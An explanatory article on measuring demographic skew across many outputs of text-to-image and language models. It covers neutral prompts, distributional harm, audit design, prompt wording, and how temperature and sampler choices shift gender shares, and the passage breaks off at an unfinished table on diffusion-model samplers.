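# Measuring Demographic Stereotyping Across Repeated Outputs of Text and Image Models

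## Why outputs have to be judged as a set

Users often ask text-to-image models and large language models for a person they have described only in part, such as an engineer for a slide, a nurse for a short story or a typical customer for a marketing plan. The output has to show a particular person, so the model fills in the gender, apparent race and age that the user left open. Researchers study what the model fills in by sending the same request many times and counting how often each demographic group appears.

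"A photo of an engineer" is a neutral prompt, meaning one that mentions a person or role but does not state the demographic attribute being measured. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) uses the term in this sense, for prompts that specify no gender, age or race. One run of the prompt gives one picture, perhaps of a man, while a thousand runs might give 970 men and 30 women. Those counts estimate the output distribution, which is each demographic group's share of all the outputs the system would give to that prompt under fixed settings. Demographic skew is the difference between the output distribution and a stated reference distribution, which might be equal shares or the make-up of the real workforce. In this example, the skew towards men is 47 percentage points if the reference is equal shares, but 19 if it is a workforce that is 78% male.

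In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked the image model Stable Diffusion 64 times for a "color portrait photograph of a competent person" and got 64 men. If each picture were a fair coin toss between a man and a woman, that would happen about once in 18 quintillion attempts. When they dropped the word "competent", 56 of the 64 pictures showed women. An output distribution therefore applies only to the exact prompt and system that produced it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports 61.5% women across 3,200 pictures from a Google model and an OpenAI model, but the two had opposite gender defaults, so the pooled figure describes neither.

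### Why the same prompt gives different people

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the next word in a story about an engineer is a pronoun, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.08. Most runs will continue with "he" and a few with "she". The rest of the story usually stays consistent with that pronoun, so a single early draw can determine the character's gender throughout.

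Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, start from a field of random noise and remove the noise in steps while the prompt steers the result. Different noise leads to a different picture. A number called the seed fixes the noise, so that the same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same picture. *One-Prompt-One-Story* (2025), which presents a method for keeping one character consistent across a series of images, includes a simple demonstration: with the prompts held constant, new seeds gave new characters and new backgrounds. The noise can decide demographic traits too. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left the image models themselves untouched, adjusted only the starting noise, and found that the perceived race and gender of the people in the pictures often changed. ("Perceived" because a generated person has no identity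 to report, only the category that a viewer or a classifier assigns.)

Each run draws its output at random, but training sets the odds, so the results can still be uneven. A 100-sided die with "man" on 97 faces is random too, but most rolls will show "man".

### Harm in one output and harm in the pattern

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, credit Barocas and colleagues (2017) with distinguishing it from allocational harm, which deprives people of opportunities or resources such as jobs and housing. They add that representational harm concerns a whole group's standing in society and so affects all its members, whether or not they are depicted.

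Some of this harm appears in a single output, such as a slur or a degrading image, and a reviewer can find it by examining that output alone. Other harm exists only in the distribution of outputs, and researchers took a while to settle on terms for it.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) drew an early version of the distinction while addressing a technical problem in training. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* separated "pointwise" constraints, which every text must meet (each one is about sports), from "distributional" constraints, which only the collection can meet (half of the texts mention a female character). *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, defined distributional biases as biases that are "not apparent in a single sample, but emerge over many samples". Its example is the sentence "The woman is a nurse", which is unobjectionable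 on its own but becomes a problem if the model disproportionately associates women with certain occupations.

In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) named the two kinds of harm instance harm and distributional harm. An instance harm is a single output or interaction "which is harmful by itself". Distributional harm comes from outputs that are "harmful in aggregate", and an evaluator can measure it only by observing the model's behaviour over many outputs. Rauh and colleagues note that "He was a doctor" does no harm alone, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when the context doesn't specify gender, could be doing distributional harm. An evaluator can sensibly aim for zero slurs but not for zero male doctors, so tests for distributional harm usually compare some quantity between groups. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues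 sorted, 13 tested for distributional harm.

The terminology varies somewhat, though. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, use "distributional bias" for a chatbot that discusses some groups more offensively than others, on average across many inputs. They had a language model write 10,000 names of groups and 100,000 question templates, inserted the names into the templates, and compared the share of offensive replies across groups. Because these prompts name the group, the results don't show which groups appear when a prompt leaves that open. Individual replies may also be insulting, so the same set of outputs can contain two harms, the insults themselves and their uneven distribution across groups.

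Being left out is the clearest case of a harm that needs a set. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, remark that erasure is especially hard to identify because it often consists of a lack of representation. Their own taxonomy deals with occurrences, and they leave the distributional approach to later work, so its examples of erasure are sentences that deny a group's existence or shut its members out. A picture of a male engineer denies nothing. A thousand of them with hardly a woman among them leave women out all the same, without one offending item that anybody could point to. (Whether seeing such a set changes what viewers believe is a separate, empirical question; the count alone cannot answer it.)

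### How little one picture can show

Suppose men hold 78% of the jobs in some occupation. A faithful generator, meaning one that matches the workforce, draws a man 78% of the time, while a skewed generator does so 97% of the time. A reviewer who sees a single picture of a man can't reliably tell which generator drew it, because both usually draw men.

The likelihood ratio measures how much this picture should change the reviewer's belief. It is the probability of the observation if the model is skewed divided by its probability if the model is faithful, here 0.97/0.78, or about 1.24. A reviewer who began at even odds should now put the chance of skew at about 55%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

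The ratios of independent draws multiply, so the evidence grows quickly with repetition:

| What the reviewer sees | Probability if skewed | Probability if faithful | Ratio, skewed to faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, a man | 97% | 78% | 1.24 to 1 |
| One picture, a woman | 3% | 22% | 0.14 to 1 |
| Twenty pictures, all men | 54% | 0.7% | 78 to 1 |
| Twenty pictures, 19 men and one woman | 34% | 3.9% | 8.6 to 1 |

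Twenty images of men in a row raise a reviewer's confidence in the skew from 50% to nearly 99%, although no single image is objectionable on its own. If one of the twenty showed a woman instead, the odds in favor of the skew would fall from 78 to 1 to less than 9 to 1, so twenty images is still a small sample. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, generated 200 images for each of 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and calculated the male and female shares for each prompt.

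The multiplication holds only if the draws are independent. If a chatbot gets twenty requests for an engineer in one conversation, its earlier answers are in its context and may lead it to vary the later ones. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore sent each request for a fictional worker in a fresh context.

By the same arithmetic, a screenshot of one male engineer does not prove skew, since the faithful generator produces a man 78% of the time and a perfectly balanced one 50% of the time. A picture of a woman does not clear a system either. If the reviewer took the first picture generated, it is real evidence, favouring the faithful generator over the skewed one by about 7 to 1. But the skewed generator will still produce about thirty women in a thousand runs, and anyone who wants a reassuring example can pick one of those. *Position* (Vladimirova,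 Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) lists this among the recurring failures of fairness testing, saying that evaluations based on one seed or a handful of outputs "overfit to randomness".

### Why checking each output cannot repair a skew

Companies already screen generated content one item at a time, but this can't catch demographic skew, because skew depends on proportions across many outputs. A filter has to pass a picture of a male engineer, since the alternative is a ban on male engineers, and it has to pass a picture of a female engineer too. If 97% of the engineers in a generator's pictures are male, the filtered set will still be 97% male.

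A filter could reduce the share of men from 97% to 78% by blocking about 89% of the pictures of men at random, even though nothing is wrong with any individual picture. But calculating that 89% requires knowing both the output distribution and the target, so someone must already have counted a set of outputs.

Raters fail for a related reason, which can be proved. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) train image models by reward, and one of their scores counts how many groups from a fixed list appear in a set of *k* images. If group *d* has probability *q* of appearing in any one image, it appears at least once in the set with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, and the expected score is the sum of these terms over the groups. When *k* is 1, each term equals *q* and the probabilities add up to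 one, so every generator gets the same expected score, whether it draws 97% men or 50%, and the score gives training no reason to change the shares. With two or more images per set, the expected score does depend on the shares and is highest when all groups are equally likely. In sets of twenty, the expected number of genders is 1.46 for the skewed generator above and 1.99 for the faithful one.

Onoda and colleagues write, "Fairness is a property of the output distribution, not of a single image." Their experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium supports this. They measured balance across five perceived-race categories on a scale from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (equal shares), using 200 occupation prompts kept out of training. On one automatic evaluator, the base model scored 0.286. Training that scored images individually left the result at 0.285, while training that scored sets of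 images raised it to 0.644. On two other evaluators, single-image scoring improved balance by about 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for set scoring.

Rating images one at a time can leave a set less varied than not rating them at all. The noise experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues used reward models, which are programs that score each picture for quality or for fit with the prompt, and adjusted the noise to raise that score. With two of the most widely used reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White by the end. Each change counted as an improvement to an individual picture, but together the changes removed most of the variety.

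Methods that target the output distribution have to evaluate a set of outputs at some point. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a "distribution-level reward" for demographic balance, computed over small batches because the full output distribution is inaccessible. In *HoloFair* (2026), the reward for a picture depends on how many of the other pictures for the same prompt fall into the same group, so an identical portrait of a man can receive a higher reward in one batch than in another.

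### Who appears, and how

The examples so far have mostly concerned who appears. A second pattern is how each group looks when it does appear. Weinmann and colleagues call the first pattern representational bias and the second presentational bias. Representational bias is easy to confuse with representational harm, which can arise from either pattern. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) measured both biases in 15,300 pictures of 153 occupations from the image model DALL-E 2.

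How a model portrays men and women usually has to be judged across a set of outputs as well. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found smiles in 72.9% of 192 pictures of women and 29.5% of 410 pictures of men. A single picture of a smiling woman at work is ordinary, so the 43-point gap is visible only when someone compares the share of smiles in each group. A developer could balance the numbers of men and women and still release a model that shows women smiling and men looking stern.

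Measuring who appears and measuring how they are portrayed also require different prompts. A neutral prompt shows whom the model draws by default, but it may produce no pictures of a group whose portrayal is being studied. Stable Diffusion's 64 pictures of competent people, for example, included no women, so women's smiles could not be measured. Weinmann and colleagues therefore used 576 pictures from neutral prompts to measure who appears, and a separate 768 from prompts that asked for "a man" or "a woman" to measure portrayal. *Strike a POSE* (2026) also specifies gender, requesting a man or a woman working in each of 20 occupations, and compares the results with pictures of men and women whose prompt mentions no job. Naming the gender guarantees enough pictures of each group, but those pictures cannot show whom the model would have drawn if the prompt had not specified a gender.

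## Choosing the system to test and writing neutral prompts

The same model can be available in several forms, and an auditor has to pick one before writing prompts. A bare model is a file of weights that the auditor runs on their own hardware, where they can see every setting. With an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), the company runs the model and may add its own steps. A consumer product such as ChatGPT can add hidden instructions, prompt rewriting, memory of earlier conversations, and filters. Any of these can change who appears in the outputs, so a figure measured on one form can't be assumed to apply to another.

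Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested only models they could run themselves. They reasoned that web interfaces and APIs conceal added instructions and settings, which the company can change without users noticing. Their choice makes the work reproducible, but it doesn't establish what users of the finished products see.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes several things a product can add to its underlying model. Classifiers check the request, a separate model checks the finished picture, and either can block the image. An optional thinking mode can also search the web, rework a basic prompt and make several images from one request. In both modes, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, repeating them in thinking mode to collect more data. Its grader found violations in 22.0% of the standard mode's images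 and 6.7% of thinking mode's. Two modes of one product can therefore give very different results on the same prompts, although this test did not concern demographics.

Filters can shift demographic shares too. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and a filter blocks 5% of the pictures of men and 30% of those of women. About 58% of the pictures users see will then be of men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites earlier audits in which chatbots moderated female-specific content more strictly than male-specific content. An auditor should therefore log refusals and blocked pictures as well as the pictures the system returns.

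Researchers need the bare model to find where a skew comes from, because it lets them change one part at a time. To find out what the public sees, they need to test the product with the settings the public uses and record the date.

### What a hidden instruction changes

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's request. Older image generators convert the user's words into numbers with a fixed text encoder. Many newer ones first pass the words through a language model, using a system prompt with instructions for interpreting or elaborating them. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues asked whether this stage adds demographic skew.

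They compared four conventional generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext) with four built on language models (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2). Their 1,024 prompts took 256 occupations through four levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain occupation | "A botanist" |
| One demographic attribute added | "An Asian botanist" |
| An action added as well | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" |
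| Expanded description | A long scene that a language model wrote from the plain occupation |

Each model generated ten images per prompt, or 10,240 in all. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Park and colleagues then scored the labels from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (the greatest possible skew), leaving out any attribute the prompt stated.

On average, the generators built on language models scored higher at every level, but the gap is modest and depends partly on which model does the labelling. With InternVL3 as labeller, Qwen-Image scored 0.867 and SANA 1.5 scored 0.862, while the four conventional generators scored between 0.806 and 0.842. With GPT-4o as labeller, the conventional generator FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.886, above SANA 1.5's 0.859.

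The eight models also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing the two families can't show that the language model causes the difference. To isolate the system prompt, Park and colleagues ran the same models with it and without it. They first looked at the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. For each plain occupation they computed its similarity to a set of male words minus its similarity to a set of female words, and removing the system prompt brought this difference closer to zero. Next they had the language model turn its internal representation back into text. With the system prompt in place, gendered words appeared often, and without it they were much rarer. The demographics in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. (Some of these generators never write such text when they make a picture, so the decoding is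 a probe of the representation and not a record of what the image generator received.)

The effect on the pictures themselves was much smaller. These are the scores for plain occupations:

| Instruction to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| New fairness instruction for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

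Across all four levels, removing the system prompt lowered Qwen-Image's score from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867, though SANA's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. Nearly all the skew therefore remains without the system prompt. This is less surprising given that Qwen-Image's default prompt is a request for details such as colour, shape, texture and spatial relationships, and doesn't mention people.

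The last row of the table shows FairPro, the method Park and colleagues propose. The language model considers which stereotypes a request might invite and then writes a new system prompt for it. The spread in scores is notable for an auditor because SANA's score on the same plain occupations ranged from 0.746 to 0.872 depending on the system prompt, which its users never see.

The expanded prompts need separate handling because many are no longer neutral. The language model turned "a credit analyst" into "a young woman in her late twenties" and gave the agricultural scientist a neatly trimmed beard. It expanded each occupation only once, so all ten pictures of the credit analyst started from the same description of a young woman. Ten women in that cell reflect a single expansion by the language model, written before any image was generated. An auditor testing a product that expands prompts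 has to let it write a new expansion for every picture.

### Which roles and situations to include

An average over occupations that people often link to stereotypes isn't an estimate for occupations in general. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, chose CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete partly because of such links, which is reasonable for a pilot.

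Extreme roles also make differences hard to see. All six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew every nurse as a woman, whatever the prompt's wording, so the 3,000 pictures of nurses showed no gender differences between the models.

A better method is to draw occupations at random from an official list, perhaps within bands (mostly male, mixed, mostly female) so that mixed occupations are included. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *ContextBias*. They started from the official US occupational classification and kept 92 roles after filtering by hand. Van der Linden and colleagues selected 41 occupations to match earlier audits, each with at least 50,000 US workers. This makes their results easier to compare with older ones, but their sample also reflects whatever led the earlier auditors to pick those jobs.

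Somebody should then check the list for gendered words. Park and colleagues' list of 256 "neutral" occupations, for example, includes "a fisherman" and "a handyman".

People ask for more than occupations. Girrbach and colleagues' 3,217 prompts also cover everyday activities, objects and settings, and traits matter too, as the 64 competent men in the previous section showed. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses an automated search to find prompts that produce skewed images. In its examples, a person playing music came out mostly male, while the word "pink" and the activity of reading shifted the images towards women. This kind of search can find skew that nobody thought to look for. But prompts selected for their skew can't show how common skew is, so they belong in a separate list from the sampled ones.

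### How much the wording matters

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, with 400 pictures per phrase from each model. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew 99.2% men for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who used only "someone" would have reported that the model draws more women than men. The average across the four phrases, 70.6% men, isn't close to the result for most of them.

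Vandewiele and colleagues varied a single adjective in "a portrait of a surgeon" and four other hospital roles, with 100 pictures for each combination of model, role and adjective. The adjectives were "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" and "beautiful", and a fifth version had none. Some of the widest and narrowest ranges from the two studies are:

| System and subject | Lowest share of men | Highest share of men |
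|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5, a person in general | 27.5% ("someone") | 99.2% ("a human being") |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, a person in general | 0.5% ("someone") | 13.5% ("a human being") |
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 5% ("beautiful") | 67% ("corporate") |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 15% ("beautiful") | 72% (no adjective) |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% (all five versions) | 100% (all five versions) |

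An auditor would readily suspect that "beautiful" biases a prompt but might overlook "corporate," and many audit prompts contain similar words. "Headshot," for example, suggests a company profile photo. Raza and colleagues used "A CEO in an office" as their neutral baseline, which already supplies a setting. Neither they nor Vandewiele and colleagues measured the effects of those particular words, so an auditor who wants to use them should run the same role with and without them.

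Leaving out all such words also causes problems. Vandewiele and colleagues found that "a surgeon" often produced a group, so they added "a portrait of". They also added words about realistic photography, because 5 of 100 trial pictures came out in other styles. These fixes are sensible as long as the auditor keeps them identical across roles and reports them as part of the prompt.

Kolli and colleagues, by contrast, found that the setting hardly mattered for strongly stereotyped roles. They generated 66,240 pictures with four models, using prompts that varied in wording and gave each role no setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one. Carpenters were men in 97% to 100% of pictures, depending on the model, and the share never moved by more than 6.7 percentage points between settings. Nurses were women in 99% of pictures from each model.

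However, Kolli and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate persistence. They also found that 93.3% of the links between roles and visual labels were stable under rewording, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The average label in that calculation appeared in only about 1% of pictures, and a label that is almost always absent has little room to change.

The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Wording can have little effect on the gender balance when a model already draws one gender nearly every time, but it can have a large effect when the model's outputs are more mixed. Since nobody knows in advance how much wording will matter for a given role, a study should test each role with several wordings and report the result for each alongside the average.

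### Languages that mark gender

Translation can make a neutral prompt gendered. English "engineer" leaves gender open, but a Spanish translator has to choose between *un ingeniero* and *una ingeniera*. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly grammatical gender alone affects generated images. The researchers collected 200 nouns from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype, such as the French *une sentinelle*, a feminine noun for a guard. They then compared each noun with its English and Chinese equivalents on three image models.

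Grammatically masculine nouns produced 73% men on average, compared with 22% for the same concepts in English. The English figure is low because these nouns describe stereotypically feminine concepts. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect, producing 38% women compared with 28% in English, and the effect sometimes reversed. For German feminine nouns, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 25% women, compared with 53% for the English equivalents.

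When an auditor translates "a photo of an engineer" into a language with gendered job titles, uses the usual masculine form, and finds more men than in English, the result reflects the grammar as well as the model's defaults. The auditor can separate the two by running the masculine form, the feminine form and a paraphrase such as "a person who works in engineering", and reporting all three. The paraphrase also needs checking, because the word for "person" has a grammatical gender in many languages.

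### Fresh contexts and batches

Repeated requests inside one conversation are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) put the same question to language models 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in 70% of the separate conversations, but in the single conversation it gave each digit about 10% of the time. Across random-choice questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one. On opinion questions, it fell only from 89% to 68%.

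Vo and colleagues conclude that tests with one question per conversation may overestimate bias. Whether they do depends on how people use the model. If a thousand users each open a new chat and ask for an engineer, no chat contains the other 999 answers, so the model can't balance them. Testing with one question per conversation reproduces what those users get.

The remedy is to start every request in a fresh context, using either a new session with memory and personal instructions switched off or an API call that includes no earlier messages. Saeed and colleagues, for example, generated their repeated images in separate sessions.

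Asking for four pictures at once is a subtler version of the same problem. A bare diffusion model produces four independent pictures if each starts from its own noise and the prompt stays as written. A product may rewrite the prompt once and generate all four pictures from the rewritten text, so a single "she" in the rewrite produces four women. It may also plan the pictures as a set and deliberately vary them.

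If each request returns *m* pictures, and the genders shown in any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* pictures carry about as much information about the overall gender share as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With batches of four and a correlation of 0.5, 400 pictures are equivalent to 160 independent ones. An auditor can avoid this by requesting one picture at a time. If the product always returns four, the auditor can keep one at random from each request, or keep them all and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between requests. Keeping one at random removes the dependence, but if the product balances its sets, the result still describes pictures from sets of four, not what a request for a single picture would give.

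Sometimes the batch is the right thing to test. A marketing team that asks for 20 customer profiles in one request will use all 20 together, so the make-up of each set matters. In batches of four, one product might always return two men and two women, while another returns four men half the time and four women the other half. Both produce 50% men overall, but the share of single-gender batches is 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

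### Prompts that ask for diversity

A prompt that asks for diversity tests how a system responds to that instruction, and the results can differ greatly from the system's default output. Raza and colleagues compared the two kinds of output on five models (DALL-E 3, Imagen 4.0, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 Image). They used ten pictures for each combination of model, occupation and prompt type, about 500 in all, and at least two human annotators labelled each picture.

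With the instruction, Grok-2's software engineers went from no women to all women, and so did its CEOs. Imagen's CEOs went from all White to 89% Asian and 11% Black. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's ten nurses went from all White to all Black, and its ten teachers went from all White to all Asian. Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection, and the new sets hardly seem more diverse than the old ones.

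In their full results, asking for diversity moved the share of women closer to half in eight of the 25 pairs of model and occupation, and further from half in another eight (once by a single point). The distance from half didn't change in the other nine. Three of those switched from all men to all women, and the other six, all for nurses or teachers, were all women with and without the instruction.

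With only ten pictures per cell, a result of 60% women is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the smaller shifts could easily be chance, though the complete flips could not.

The flips may happen because a picture of one person can't be diverse. A model that applies the instruction to each picture separately may pick a woman as the less expected CEO, and do the same in every later request because it has no record of the earlier ones. If so, the same instruction should work better when the user asks for ten CEOs in a single request. Raza and colleagues did not test this, and a test would need to treat each batch as one observation.

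## Temperature and decoding in text models

A text model computes probabilities for each token, and its software picks one according to decoding settings. The best known of these is temperature. The same model can describe men in 70% of its responses to a prompt at one temperature and 94% at another, so interpreting a skew in generated text requires knowing the decoding settings.

### One choice between two options

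The model computes a score for each possible next token. The software divides every score by the temperature, *T*, exponentiates the results, and divides each by their total to get probabilities. This has the same effect as taking the probabilities at *T* = 1, raising each to the power 1/*T*, and rescaling them to add up to one.

Suppose the next word is either "he", with probability *p*, or "she", with probability 1 − *p*. The rescaling multiplies both by the same number, which cancels out of their ratio, so the odds of "he" become

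(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*T*)

If *p* is 0.70, the odds at *T* = 1 are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds rise to 5.44 to 1, a share of 84%. Greedy decoding, the limit as *T* approaches zero, always takes the more probable word.

| Temperature | Share of "he" if *p* = 0.70 | Share of "he" if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 94% | over 99.9% |
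| 0.5 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 96% |

Lowering the temperature increases the share of whichever option already leads, and an exact tie stays a tie at every temperature. Raising it above 1 moves the shares towards equality, but slowly when the lead is large. A default option with a 99% share falls only to about 96% at *T* = 1.5, and bringing it down to 70% would take a temperature of about 5.4. The formula also holds for the odds between any two tokens in a vocabulary of thousands, so very high temperatures ruin the text by raising the chances of all the nonsensical tokens along with those of "she".

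### Truncation

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose total reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If "he" has a probability of 95% and "she" has 5%, "he" reaches the threshold alone, and the system will never choose "she" at that point in the text, however many times the auditor runs the prompt.

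With only two options, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes any minority below 10%, so a model that gives men 91% and one that gives them 99.9% produce identical outputs. Temperature can change whether an option is removed. If the software applies temperature first, the same threshold removes every minority below 25% at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 1.5, a 5% option rises to 12% and is kept.

Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens, often dozens, whatever their probabilities. It is less likely to delete the second most probable pronoun.

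### Why a whole story can behave differently

The formula describes the draw of a single token, but a story takes many draws, and the earlier ones may already have determined the first pronoun. A story that opens with "Sarah" will almost certainly continue with "she" at any ordinary temperature, so the model effectively set the character's gender when it drew the name.

Temperature affects names differently from pronouns because there are so many more names. If a model opens with "Sarah" 30% of the time and with each of ten men's names 7% of the time, 70% of its protagonists are men at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, the software squares every probability before rescaling, which gives Sarah 0.09 and the ten men's names 0.049 in total. Men then make up 35% of the protagonists, and under greedy decoding every protagonist is Sarah. With pronouns, the same drop in temperature raised the male share from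 70% to 84%.

Pooling results over many prompts can hide the effect of temperature. If a model gives men a 70% share in five occupations and a 30% share in five others, the pooled share is 50% at every temperature, but greedy decoding produces only men in the first five occupations and only women in the other five.

In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, for short stories and fictional biographies about people in 60 occupations. Women were 78.6% of the protagonists at *T* = 1, 79.3% at *T* = 0.7 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. If gender had been a single choice with a 78.6% majority, greedy decoding would have raised the share to 100%. Greedy decoding returns the same story every time for a given prompt, so each of the 180 prompts must have produced a protagonist of only one gender, and 147 women out of 180 would give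 81.7%. The pooled share moved by three points while the variety within each prompt disappeared. Only measures taken prompt by prompt, such as the top-1 share (the share of outputs in the single most common group), can detect that loss of variety.

### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

When the measured outcome depends on a single token, such as "he" or "she", an auditor may not need to sample outputs. Anyone who runs the model directly can read its probabilities for both words, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Reading the probabilities once replaces hundreds of runs and avoids sampling noise.

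In an ordinary language model, the probability of a pronoun depends on the words before it, so the probability measured after "The engineer said that" applies only to that sentence. Finding the pronoun's probability across stories in general would require adding up its probability after every possible opening, weighted by how likely each opening is. Sampling is the practical way to estimate that sum.

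Diffusion language models make it easier to measure a model's probabilities before any sampling rule is applied. Like diffusion image models, they produce the whole output over several steps, but they start from blank positions, called masks, and fill in a few at a time in no fixed order. Even when every position is blank, the network gives a probability for every token at each one. Che and colleagues ran two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, once on fully blank output, found the early position most likely to hold a gendered pronoun, and calculated the female share of the pronoun probability there. They call this share the model's belief. For a story about a manager, LLaDA's was 66%.

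To check the approach, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 prompts at *T* = 1, with no truncation and one token per step. In theory, these settings reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. They then compared the share of female pronouns in the stories with the share predicted from the blank canvas. Both measures ranked the prompts almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. The average gap was 4.9 percentage points, of which sampling noise alone would account for 3.2. Sampling took 11,520 runs of the network per prompt, compared with one for the prediction.

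### Samplers that discard minority tokens

LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to the manager being a woman, but its default sampler made the manager a woman in 21% of the stories. Che and colleagues traced such gaps to two features of the sampler.

At each step, LLaDA's default sampler draws a candidate token for every blank position. It keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities and blanks out the others to draw again later. Suppose a position gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. A drawn "he" scores 0.6, while a drawn "she" scores only 0.4, so the sampler is more likely to discard it. Che and colleagues call this peeking, because the decision to keep a position depends on which token was drawn there. In one LLaDA step they examined, a position that had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28. The same position ranked 3rd under a rule that scores each position by its most probable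 token, regardless of which token was drawn.

Peeking multiplies the odds of the more probable option, on top of the effect of temperature. Che and colleagues estimated the factor at about 2.3 for LLaDA, enough to lower an option's probability from 40% to 22%. For Dream, where peeking is optional, they estimated it at about 50, with wide uncertainty (21 to 185).

This can't fully explain the result for the manager, because women started as the majority there and peeking should have raised their share. The other feature is the order in which the sampler fills the canvas. It fills the positions with the highest confidence first, and much of the text is often in place before the first pronoun is chosen.

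An example adapted from Che and colleagues shows how the order in which words are chosen can decide gender. A model assigns probabilities of 35% to "he shouted", 25% to "he spoke", 40% to "she spoke" and 0% to "she shouted". With these probabilities, a greedy sampler that picks the pronoun first takes "he" (60%) and then "shouted", while one that picks the verb first takes "spoke" (65%) and then "she" (62%). At *T* = 1 the order would not affect how often each sentence appears, but at lower temperatures it does.

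LLaDA wrote more stories about men when it first filled the positions it was most confident about. Che and colleagues had it begin stories in either confidence order or random order, using prompts for which the model's own probability of a woman was between 40% and 60%. They saved each partial story just before its first gendered word, then had the same sampler finish all of them in random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories begun in confidence order and 49% of those begun in random order. Filling more tokens per step, which saves computing time, also raised the share of men. On similarly balanced prompts, the default sampler produced 55% men when it filled one token per step and 80% when it filled four.

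Across all 60 occupations, Che and colleagues fitted a line relating the log-odds of a woman in the output to the log-odds in the model's own probabilities. A slope above 1 means that the sampler widens the differences between occupations, and LLaDA's default had a slope of 1.80. For an occupation with a 66% probability of a woman, the line gives about 60% women in the output, so the manager, at 21%, falls far below it.

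Peeking is also responsible for only part of the 1.80. These stories used *T* = 0.5 and top-p of 0.9, and by the one-token formula that temperature alone would give a slope of 2. When Che and colleagues changed one line of code to stop the peeking and left the other settings alone, the slope was still 1.53. They put the contribution of peeking at 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.51. (It shrinks to 0.15, with an interval that includes zero, if simple pronoun counts replace the language model that labelled the protagonists. Human annotators sided with the language model far more often where the two disagreed.)

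Since the temperature was low, the obvious remedy is to raise it. Che and colleagues tried this without truncation, and rated the fluency of the text from 1 to 5:

| Temperature | Slope, LLaDA default | Slope without peeking | Fluency without peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
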